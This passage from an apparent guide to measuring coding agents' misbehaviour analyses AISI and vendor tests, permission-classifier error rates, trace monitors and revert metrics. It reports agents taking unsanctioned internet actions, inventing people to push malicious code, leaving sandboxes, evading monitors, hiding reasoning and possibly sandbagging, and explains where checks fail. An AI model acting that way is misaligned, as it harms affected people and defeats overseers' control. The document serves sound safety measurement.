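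AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because it used another language model to find the attempts, and that model may have missed some. The rates can't be generalised to ordinary programming, where few users ask an agent to break into anything.

The July exercise produced fewer but much more serious cases. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. The report gives the totals and the number of runs for two models. The remaining figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

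| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

A repeat of the exercise could give quite different percentages, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent and the runs influenced each other. That agent, or another in the same exercise, left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

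The worst case also shows why a team should count actions separately from the plan they belong to. An agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to argue for it. It completed both actions, but a human maintainer blocked the attack by refusing the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says some of the actions had a limited effect. Despite the deception, AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task, which is closer to overeagerness than to pursuing a goal of its own.

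AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

In September, AISI reported on a new test based on such attacks, this time with no real network. Other language models simulated the internet and produced the results of every command, so no run could have caused harm. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in a simulated attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

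OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gives different figures for AISI's test of Astra. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was in scope, the model took malicious actions outside the scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more explicitly excluded the internet, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. The 12% probably differs from the 29.2% because the test version or counting method was different, so the 0.4% should be compared only with the 12%. The drop shows that a clearly stated boundary prevents most of this behaviour, at least in simulation.

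The main doubt is whether Astra knew that nothing was real. It often considered the possibility and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the systems were simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act on real ones. However, in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly called real systems simulated and then attacked them.

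### Measures in the newest system cards

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains several tests of whether the model stays within its limits. The model's results vary greatly depending on how the test is designed.

| What OpenAI counted | Exposure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for a way around a warning or access error | Runs that start just after the barrier | 64% | 19% |
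| Retrying or getting around an action that an automatic reviewer had refused | Runs that start just after the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Attacking an off-limits system during a hacking task chosen for its difficulty | Runs | 55.4% | 0% |
| Taking a destructive action in workplace software, without a policy on when to ask the user | Test tasks | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Serious flags in replayed coding tasks | 54,218 tasks | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |

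In the tests of warnings and refusals, each run begins after the agent has hit a barrier. The 19% is therefore how often Astra oversteps after a warning, not how often it oversteps in general. If it met such a warning in 1% of sessions, it would overstep this way in about 0.2% of all sessions.

OpenAI designed the workplace test to be adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. It covered email, browsing, sales software and project management. The result of zero destructive actions is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about commands on a live database. Astra still had an unwanted outcome in 3.4% of these tasks, mostly unauthorised transactions and data leaks. With the policy in place, the figure was 3.0%.

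The replayed coding tasks come closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models produce a new ending. A language model supplied the results of the tool calls, and a monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The difference between 73 and 34 flags is too large for chance alone to explain. The total fell, but Astra received more flags for searching for credentials.

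There are two reasons to be cautious about the lower total. First, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task where either model showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Second, some of the improvement could be misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitor missed, which is harder to rule out. The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there.

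A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, questions the zero in the hacking test because Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI cautions that the test used only two planted systems and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

Anthropic measures similar behaviour in a deliberately weakened sandbox. For the November release of Claude Mythos 5.2, it ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which an agent could solve only by leaving the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of them. The figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These rates probably overstate how often an agent would leave its sandbox in ordinary work, where it can usually finish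 the task without doing so. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic's Siren test, published later that month, separates attempts to reach outside resources from actual misuse. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports misuse in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The figures for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are well below those from the November release, so companies should not compare scores across the two tests. Both tests suggest that the newer models overstep much less often. The models ran without the protections of the released products, and Anthropic does not present the rates as estimates of everyday behaviour. As in AISI's test of Astra,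 stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts.

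## How many violations the checks and reviewers miss

A count of violations includes only those that a log recorded or that a program or person detected. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, one of which tried an administrative purge command with several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. A gate refused the command seven times and logged the attempts. The mock service's log did not include them, presumably because the requests never reached the service, so a team counting violations from that log would have reported none.

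### What each detector can pick up

| Detector | What it can pick up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access-control log | Requests that a rule or permission refused | Unauthorised actions that the agent's credentials allowed |
| Automated check before each action | Commands that look dangerous or go beyond the user's request | Effects that the text of the command does not show, and actions that skip the check |
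| Monitor that reads traces afterwards | Patterns across a whole session, including results and any stored reasoning | Anything missing from the trace |
| People | Facts from outside the session, such as which table holds live orders | Whatever they approve without reading or never look at |

Access-control logs have a second gap, because many written rules have no matching control. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files. No permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", for example, because permission patterns don't inspect file contents. An automated classifier estimated that built-in controls could cover 16.6% of the rules, and labels from human annotators suggested that the true share was lower. An agent could therefore break most of these rules without triggering a refusal.

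The automated check in Claude Code is a second language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to approve something, and the results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, the classifier may be unable to determine where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

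### Anthropic's error rates of March 2026

A check's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage reviews only the flagged actions, using written reasoning. Adding it cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because false positives add up over a session. In a session of 200 harmless calls, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17, while the two stages together would block fewer than one.

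The final 0.4% rate is based on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, but the final 17% rate is based on only 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. If the classifier missed 9 of the 52, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%.

That interval covers only the uncertainty from the small sample. The way Anthropic found the 52 cases could also bias the result, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to recognise too. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, which suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of action.

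In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly took the user's request as consent. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic says it has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good. It also advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

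### How people compare

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

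The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If people and the classifier failed independently, testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, rather than 6. Commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a human reviewer may add less protection than the separate rates imply.

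The setting was artificial because the testers were not working on their own code and faced no consequences for mistakes. An engineer might read a prompt about her own production database more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The decline over long sessions looks like fatigue, but it may also have appeared because the testers who got through more than 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

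Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this study. This weakens the classifier's result, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every dangerous command. Planted commands that are clearly dangerous may also be easier to catch than the plausible steps an overeager agent takes in real work.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support making the automated check the default, so an independent replication with the planted commands made public would be very useful. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a modest bias to explain, which is a good reason not to treat a person's approval as proof that an action was safe.

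### Why a 97% approval rate says little

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. It may be right, but most prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval, so the rate would be high even if people read every prompt.

Two reviewers who each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands, can have the same 97% approval rate even if one refuses all 10 dangerous commands and the other approves them all. This happens if the first also refuses 20 harmless commands and the second refuses 30.

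Anthropic contrasts the 3% of prompts that users refuse with the 39% of plans that they reject. This shows that users engage more with plans, but they reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. The approval rate also excludes any action that never produced a prompt, including the agent's commands in the quarter of interactive sessions that start with prompts switched off. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, a team has to know which prompts were dangerous, as Anthropic did in the tester study.

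### Independent tests with worse results

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for work on servers and deployments. The requests made the user's goal clear but left the exact target, the extent of the change or its risk open. The researchers then compared 253 actions that changed something with an answer key they had already set. More than a third were of a type that Claude Code allows without consulting the classifier, so the table gives the miss rate both with and without them.

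OpenAI has published figures for a similar check in Codex, in which a separate agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Like Anthropic, OpenAI was testing its own product.

| Source and product | Test set | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Real actions that someone had noticed, and real traffic | 17% | 0.4% |
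| Ji and colleagues, Claude Code | Ambiguous requests, all changes | 81.0% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, Claude Code | Ambiguous requests, only changes that the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex | Artificial overeager actions, and real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |

Chance can't explain the difference between 17% and 81%, because the interval for the second figure runs from 73.8% to 87.4%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of requests and say their result does not contradict Anthropic's. Their test concentrates on unclear consent, which also caused most of the misses Anthropic examined. A team whose engineers write short, loose requests should expect a miss rate closer to 81% than a team whose engineers name the exact table and server. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since that test in April, for example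 by giving it information on whether a project has unsaved work before a command that could discard that work.

The Codex figures may overstate wrong refusals. Trębacz and colleagues measured them against requests that users had approved, and if people often approve dangerous commands, some of those refusals were correct. The reviewer also covers only a small part of the agent's work. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer, which refused 7 of the other 720. Those refusals don't measure violations inside the sandbox, such as an agent deleting the wrong files within its own project.

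Checks and reviewers can also miss a harmful command when its text doesn't show what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a database migration. The agent runs the project's migration command as asked, but the project's own script also drops three tables. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's automatic mode on two sets of tasks. Harm resulted in 14.8% of the tasks where careless handling of a reasonable request causes damage, and in 62.7% of the tasks where the damage was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run.

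These figures are not miss rates, because an agent can avoid harm without the check's help. Wu and colleagues also used another company's model as the classifier, so their results apply to the check's design rather than the product Anthropic ships.

The second test shows why a stricter check would not solve the problem. Each dangerous task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. When Wu and colleagues gave their own approver only the text of the session, harm fell to 17.6%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. They then ran each command in a disposable copy of the system and gave the approver a report of what had changed before it decided. Harm fell to 7.8%, and the approver blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy, because nobody can take back a message sent to an outside service. Wu and colleagues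 designed the method and the second test, so the method needs testing by others.

### How many blocks are real

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous and Anthropic's March rates apply. The check blocks 83% of the dangerous calls, or about 8, and misses about 2. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, or about 40. Only about 17% of the 48 blocks stop a dangerous call. If 100 of the calls were dangerous, that share would be about 68%.

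The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from Gusto, the payroll firm where about 10% of sessions included a refusal. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong refusal, so wrong refusals alone could produce Gusto's figure.

### Correcting the count

A team that knows both error rates can estimate the number of violations from the number of flags. The flags consist of the dangerous actions that the check caught and the harmless actions that it flagged by mistake:

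flag rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With 48 flags in 10,000 calls, the correction gives (0.0048 − 0.004) / (1 − 0.004 − 0.17), or about 0.001, which is the correct rate of 10 dangerous calls in 10,000.

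The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. The table shows how slightly wrong rates change the estimate, first for a company with few violations and then for one with many.

| Error rates used | Estimate from 48 flags in 10,000 calls | Estimate from 866 flags in 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% false positives, 17% false negatives | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.3% false positives, 17% false negatives | 22 | 1,011 |
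| 0.5% false positives, 17% false negatives | Below zero | 989 |
| 0.4% false positives, 9% false negatives | 9 | 912 |
| 0.4% false positives, 30% false negatives | 11 | 1,187 |

When violations are rare, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate can double the estimate or push it below zero. Even a test on 10,000 calls can't measure that rate more precisely than this. The false-negative rate is much less certain, but its uncertainty moves the estimate by only one or two calls. It matters more when violations are common. A company with few violations should therefore not publish a corrected rate from this formula. It can instead have people examine all 48 flags and report the number that turn out to be real, about 8, as a minimum.

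The correction fails on a test set like the one Ji and colleagues used. On that set, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the harmless ones. A block therefore gave almost no information about whether an action was unauthorised, and the formula's denominator is about −0.02.

Error rates also change when a vendor updates the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's classifier with artificial cases and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. After such an update, a company's count of blocked violations can rise even if its agents behave as before. A chart of blocks over time should therefore mark each new version of the check.

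Measuring the false-negative rate on a company's own traffic is slow. In the example with 10 dangerous calls, someone would have to read about 5,900 unflagged calls to find one miss. A team can work faster by sampling mainly from calls that can delete data, change permissions or send something outside the company, provided it records how it drew the sample. Planting known dangerous actions is faster still, but it measures only how well the check catches the kinds of action that were planted.

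### Monitors that read the trace afterwards

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misaligned behaviour, which it takes to include overeagerness. Most of the unmonitored traffic came from custom or local set-ups. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was then among OpenAI's most powerful models. It read the whole session, including the tool calls and the agent's reasoning, and people reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents disguising commands and trying to upload files to the public internet, but OpenAI had found no real case of deliberate sabotage.

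The monitor read 99.9% of traffic, but that figure does not measure how much misbehaviour it caught. As evidence on that, OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported on their own, as well as other cases. This is reassuring, but it is an easy test because employees report only what they notice. The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had caught all of them, its true miss rate on such cases could still be nearly 10%.

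The half-hour target is better suited to investigating violations than preventing them, since a command that deletes a table takes effect immediately. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all GPT-6 Astra work that uses tools, both internally and for customers. Internally, the system alerts people who can stop the work.

The number of alerts depends heavily on how serious an action must be to count. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, the monitor graded behaviour from 0 to 4. It gave Astra a 1 or 2 in 13.62% of tasks, a 3 in 0.063%, and never a 4. It would therefore flag about one task in seven if the cut-off were 1, but only about one in 1,600 if it were 3.

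These grades relied on the model's written reasoning, which is less informative for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with Astra, reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models that do not depend on reading their reasoning.

OpenAI also measured how well its models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Among reasoning texts of similar length, Astra followed them in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, when asked a trivia question and told to think about something else, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on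 tasks it could solve only by reasoning in writing.

Serious flags in the replayed tasks fell from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for Astra, and less informative reasoning could account for part of that drop. If the two models had seriously misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have had to catch less than half as large a share of Astra's serious misbehaviour as of Sol's, for instance 42% instead of 90%. A gap that large seems unlikely, so less informative reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But OpenAI does not publish the monitor's miss rate on these tasks, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the drop reflects better behaviour.

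Reading the agent's actions helps most in catching the failures that matter for running systems. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that could see the actions did much better than monitors that saw only the reasoning. OpenAI also expects that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough without the reasoning. For example, the agent's commands would show that it deleted a database, whatever the model wrote beforehand.

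Actions are much weaker evidence when an agent deliberately does poor work, because the result can look like an honest mistake. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, OpenAI admits in its system card that it would probably not catch Astra doing this covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was already doing so on some safety tasks, though this is one researcher's suspicion, not a finding. His colleague Tomek Korbak, quoted in The Stack, was worried about the wider trend and said that reading the model's reasoning "has no good substitute now".

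## Rollbacks, reverts and failed changes

A faulty change can pass every permission check, because a user asked for it and a colleague approved it. The fault shows up only later, when a service breaks or someone has to undo the work. Software teams counted such repairs long before coding agents existed, and their measures still work for agents if the team can trace each repair to the change that made it necessary.

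### Four measures and their formulas

Many teams take their definitions from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google Cloud. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, by DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, defines the last three measures in the table. Researchers like the revert rate, which is not a DORA measure, because they can compute it from the code history alone.

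| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Revert rate | Changes merged in a period and reverted within a fixed time ÷ all changes merged in that period |
| Change failure rate | Deployments that needed immediate intervention ÷ all deployments |
| Rework rate | Unplanned deployments made because of an incident ÷ all deployments |
| Recovery time | Time the service recovered − time the deployment failed |

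Suppose a team deploys a service 200 times in a month and 10 of those deployments go wrong. The team fixes six of them with urgent new deployments, which are among the 200, and rolls back the other four. The change failure rate is 5% and the rework rate is 3%. If the team's tools also log each rollback as a deployment, 10 of 204 deployments are unplanned, so the rework rate rises to 4.9% although nothing about the service has changed.

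The definitions have also changed. According to *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026), recovery time used to include failures with outside causes, such as a data centre outage. Since 2023 it has covered only failures caused by a change to the live system. DORA added the rework rate in 2024.

Only deployments to the live system belong in these formulas. Vercel, a hosting company, says it handles about six million deployments a day and that agents trigger more than half of them. The software blogger paddo points out in *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026) that this figure includes previews, which customers never see. Counting previews would make almost any team's failure rate look very low.

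### Tracing a failure back to an agent

To establish that an agent's change caused an incident, a team first matches the incident to a deployment by comparing its start time with the deployment log and checking whether undoing the deployment ended it. Next, the team lists the commits added since the previous deployment and tests or reverts them one at a time until it finds the faulty one. Finally, it uses the commit's signature or the agent's trace to identify who wrote it. Since signatures are often missing, a commit without one should count as "unknown" rather than "human" unless other evidence shows who wrote it.

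Some incidents happen without a code deployment. In November 2025, a change to database permissions at the internet company Cloudflare produced an oversized file that crashed its software, and the outage lasted nearly six hours. The crash also required a software defect, paddo notes, but the permissions change that triggered it did not go through the process that governs code. Similarly, an agent that deletes a live database table from the shell does not affect the change failure rate. A team that lets agents run commands directly needs to track the resulting harm separately.

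A deployment may also combine changes by several authors. If agents write 30% of a team's changes and each deployment contains ten randomly chosen changes, about 97% of deployments will include at least one AI-written change. A team that blames AI whenever such a change is present would blame it for nearly every failure, even if people had made all the mistakes. Smaller deployments make the faulty change easier to find, and Harvey recommends them because they are easier to recover from.

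Many repairs never appear as reverts. Git's revert command records the identifier of the commit it undoes, so these reverts are easy to count. But a programmer can also correct the faulty line in an ordinary change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looked for such repairs to agents' merged pull requests. Within 30 days of merging, 22.9% of these pull requests were followed by another that might have been a fix, and 4.5% by one that the researchers verified as a fix.

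Only half of the fixes in those 30 days came within the first week, so a change merged yesterday has had little time to fail. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes evenly over a month, and 45 of them will need a fix within 30 days of merging. At that pace, a team that counts fixes on the last day of the month will find fewer than 30 of the 45. This undercount makes AI-written changes look more reliable by comparison whenever agents' share of the work is growing, because their changes are then newer on average. The team can avoid the error by following every change for the same length of time and leaving out any too recent to have been followed that long.

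### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from inside a single company, a mid-sized software business. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The analysis covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

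Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share that were reverts fell slightly.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. If the missing reviews had been stopping many serious faults, reverts should have become more common.

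This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. It is much weaker evidence that AI-written changes fail as rarely as human ones, because the study counted pull requests that were themselves reverts and did not trace each one to the change it undid. AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the target was announced, but that result concerns who writes the reverts and does not directly compare how often AI and human changes fail. An engineer who undoes an agent's change by hand would produce a revert without the AI label.

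Repairs made without a revert are harder to judge. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code.

As a partial check, the study looked at what pull request authors did in the week after a merge. They opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-labelled pull request than after other pull requests. They also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The check does not show whether a fix touched the same code, and it misses fixes by colleagues.

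When output doubles, even a flat failure rate means more failures. A team that merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 2% of them has 20 reverts. At 2,090 changes and the same rate, it has about 42, and it would have to cut the rate to just under 1% to stay at 20. The rate is the better figure for judging an agent because it shows whether the average change has become riskier, while the total shows how often users may run into a fault and engineers have to drop other work to repair one.

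The number of reverts per developer can rise while reverts fall as a share of pull requests. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at this company multiplied reverts per developer by 1.4 and all pull requests by 1.8, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth.

### Reverts and surviving code in public projects

Public repositories allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can see which commit each revert undid. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. Aider, an open-source agent, had a revert rate of 0.17%, 82% below the rate for the human commits it was compared with. OpenHands, another open-source agent, had a rate 34% above the human one. Revert rates evidently differ too much between agents for a single figure on "AI code" to be useful.

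Data on fixes are less favourable to agents. *Who Finishes the Job?* compared agents' pull requests with human ones in the same repositories and found that the agents' had 1.62 times the odds of receiving a verified fix within 30 days. Both findings could be right, since a low revert rate may partly reflect quick repairs. For agents' pull requests, the same agent wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes, and a team has less reason to revert a change that an agent can repair in minutes. The definition of a fix also affects the measured rate more than who wrote the code does, since counting possible fixes instead of verified ones raises the agents' rate fivefold.

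Another approach is to measure how long individual lines of code last before someone modifies them. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.75 means that, at any given age, an agent-written line was 25% less likely to be modified than a human-written one. The ratio was 0.75 for GitHub Copilot and 0.69 for Codex, each based on about 490 pull requests. For Claude Code it was 1.66, but that figure comes from only 31 pull requests, one of which supplied a third of the lines. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.81 to 3.41, so the data are compatible with no difference from human-written code.

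These results depend heavily on method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that the same code by Devin, an autonomous agent, can appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner, depending on how researchers track and weight the lines, how long they follow them and which human code they compare it with. Survival is also a poor measure of quality, since a line may last because it works well, because nobody uses it or because developers are afraid to change it.

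### Industry surveys and telemetry

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses a survey rather than deployment logs. The survey ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025, and TechTarget puts the number of respondents at 5,000. According to Google Cloud (2025), greater use of AI went with less stable software delivery. DORA attributes this to a larger volume of changes exposing weak testing and slow feedback. The report gives effects in standard deviations, which readers cannot convert into a number of failed deployments.

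The survey also predates much of the current use of agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey.

DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) includes a calculator for the costs and benefits of AI. In its sample calculation, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. This rise is an assumption used to estimate the cost of downtime, not a measured result (InfoQ, 2026).

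Companies that sell engineering tools have published more dramatic numbers. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* uses telemetry, data collected automatically from development systems, and Opsera (2026) also analysed data on developers' work. New Relic and Undo instead surveyed managers for their views. paddo reports New Relic's survey, and *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports Undo's.

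| Source | What the company sells | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faros | Engineering analytics | Telemetry on 22,000 developers | Incidents per pull request up 242.7%, bugs per developer up 54% |
| Opsera | A software delivery platform | Data on more than 250,000 developers | Fewer bugs escape testing, but 15–18% more security vulnerabilities per line |
| New Relic, in paddo | Monitoring software | Views of 200 engineering leaders | 78% report more incidents traceable to AI-written code |
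| Undo, in Stokel-Walker | Debugging software | Views of 300 engineering leaders | 81% report an AI-linked incident or outage in the past six months |

A rise of 242.7% means about 3.4 times as many incidents per pull request. How much this matters depends on the starting rate. For example, a rise from 1 to 3.4 incidents per 10,000 pull requests would matter little to a small team. As paddo points out, Faros's data do not link individual changes to later failures, so they cannot show that AI-written changes caused the extra incidents. Opsera's finding on bugs points in the opposite direction, and both companies benefit if customers believe that AI-written code needs closer monitoring.

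He et al. had no product to sell, so their finding on reverts deserves more trust than either vendor's figures. But their study can't refute Faros's claim, because they did not measure incidents and the company they studied was an unusually favourable place to adopt AI.

The managers' answers are even weaker evidence about failure rates. New Relic's 78% is the share of leaders who perceive an increase, which could be of any size. Undo's 81% would not be surprising even if AI-written code were safer than human code, because a large company that uses AI for much of its code is likely to have at least one AI-linked incident in six months. Yet 94% of the leaders in the New Relic survey rated AI-written code as better than human code at review. The faults may only become visible later, or leaders may more readily remember incidents that involved AI.

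Chance can also produce changes that look like an effect of AI. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports in *State of AI impact in engineering* that change failure rates at many organisations now swing by 3 percentage points around a benchmark of 4%. A team that deploys 100 times a month, with a constant 4% risk of failure for each deployment, would see a swing at least that large in about one month in five.

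### Comparing AI and human changes fairly

AI-written and human-written changes usually differ in ways that affect how often they fail. In the invented example below, developers revert AI-written changes less often than human-written ones among both small and large changes. The overall revert rate is still higher for AI-written changes, because the agent writes most of the large changes and developers revert large changes more often.

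| | AI-written changes | AI reverts | Human changes | Human reverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 2 (1.0%) | 800 | 12 (1.5%) |
| Large | 800 | 32 (4.0%) | 200 | 10 (5.0%) |
| All | 1,000 | 34 (3.4%) | 1,000 | 22 (2.2%) |

AI-assisted changes do tend to be larger. After the target was announced at He and colleagues' company, the median AI-labelled pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. In public repositories, *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that the largest commits were almost twice as common among AI-assisted commits as among human ones. Dividing reverts by lines of code would be a poor correction for size, because an agent could improve its score by writing longer code for the same job. Comparing changes within the same size band avoids this problem.

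Risk is harder to adjust for. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found changes that might break other software relying on the code in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of human ones. The agents may have been more careful, or people may have kept the riskier work for themselves. Sorting changes by what the finished code does could hide a real difference in care, so teams should sort them by facts known before anyone writes the code, such as whether the task involves payments, access rights or the structure of a database.

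Revert rates also depend on how closely changes are reviewed, not just on who wrote them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI help received no review or comment from anyone else. If human-only changes get closer review, reviewers catch some of their faults before merging, which lowers the later revert rate.

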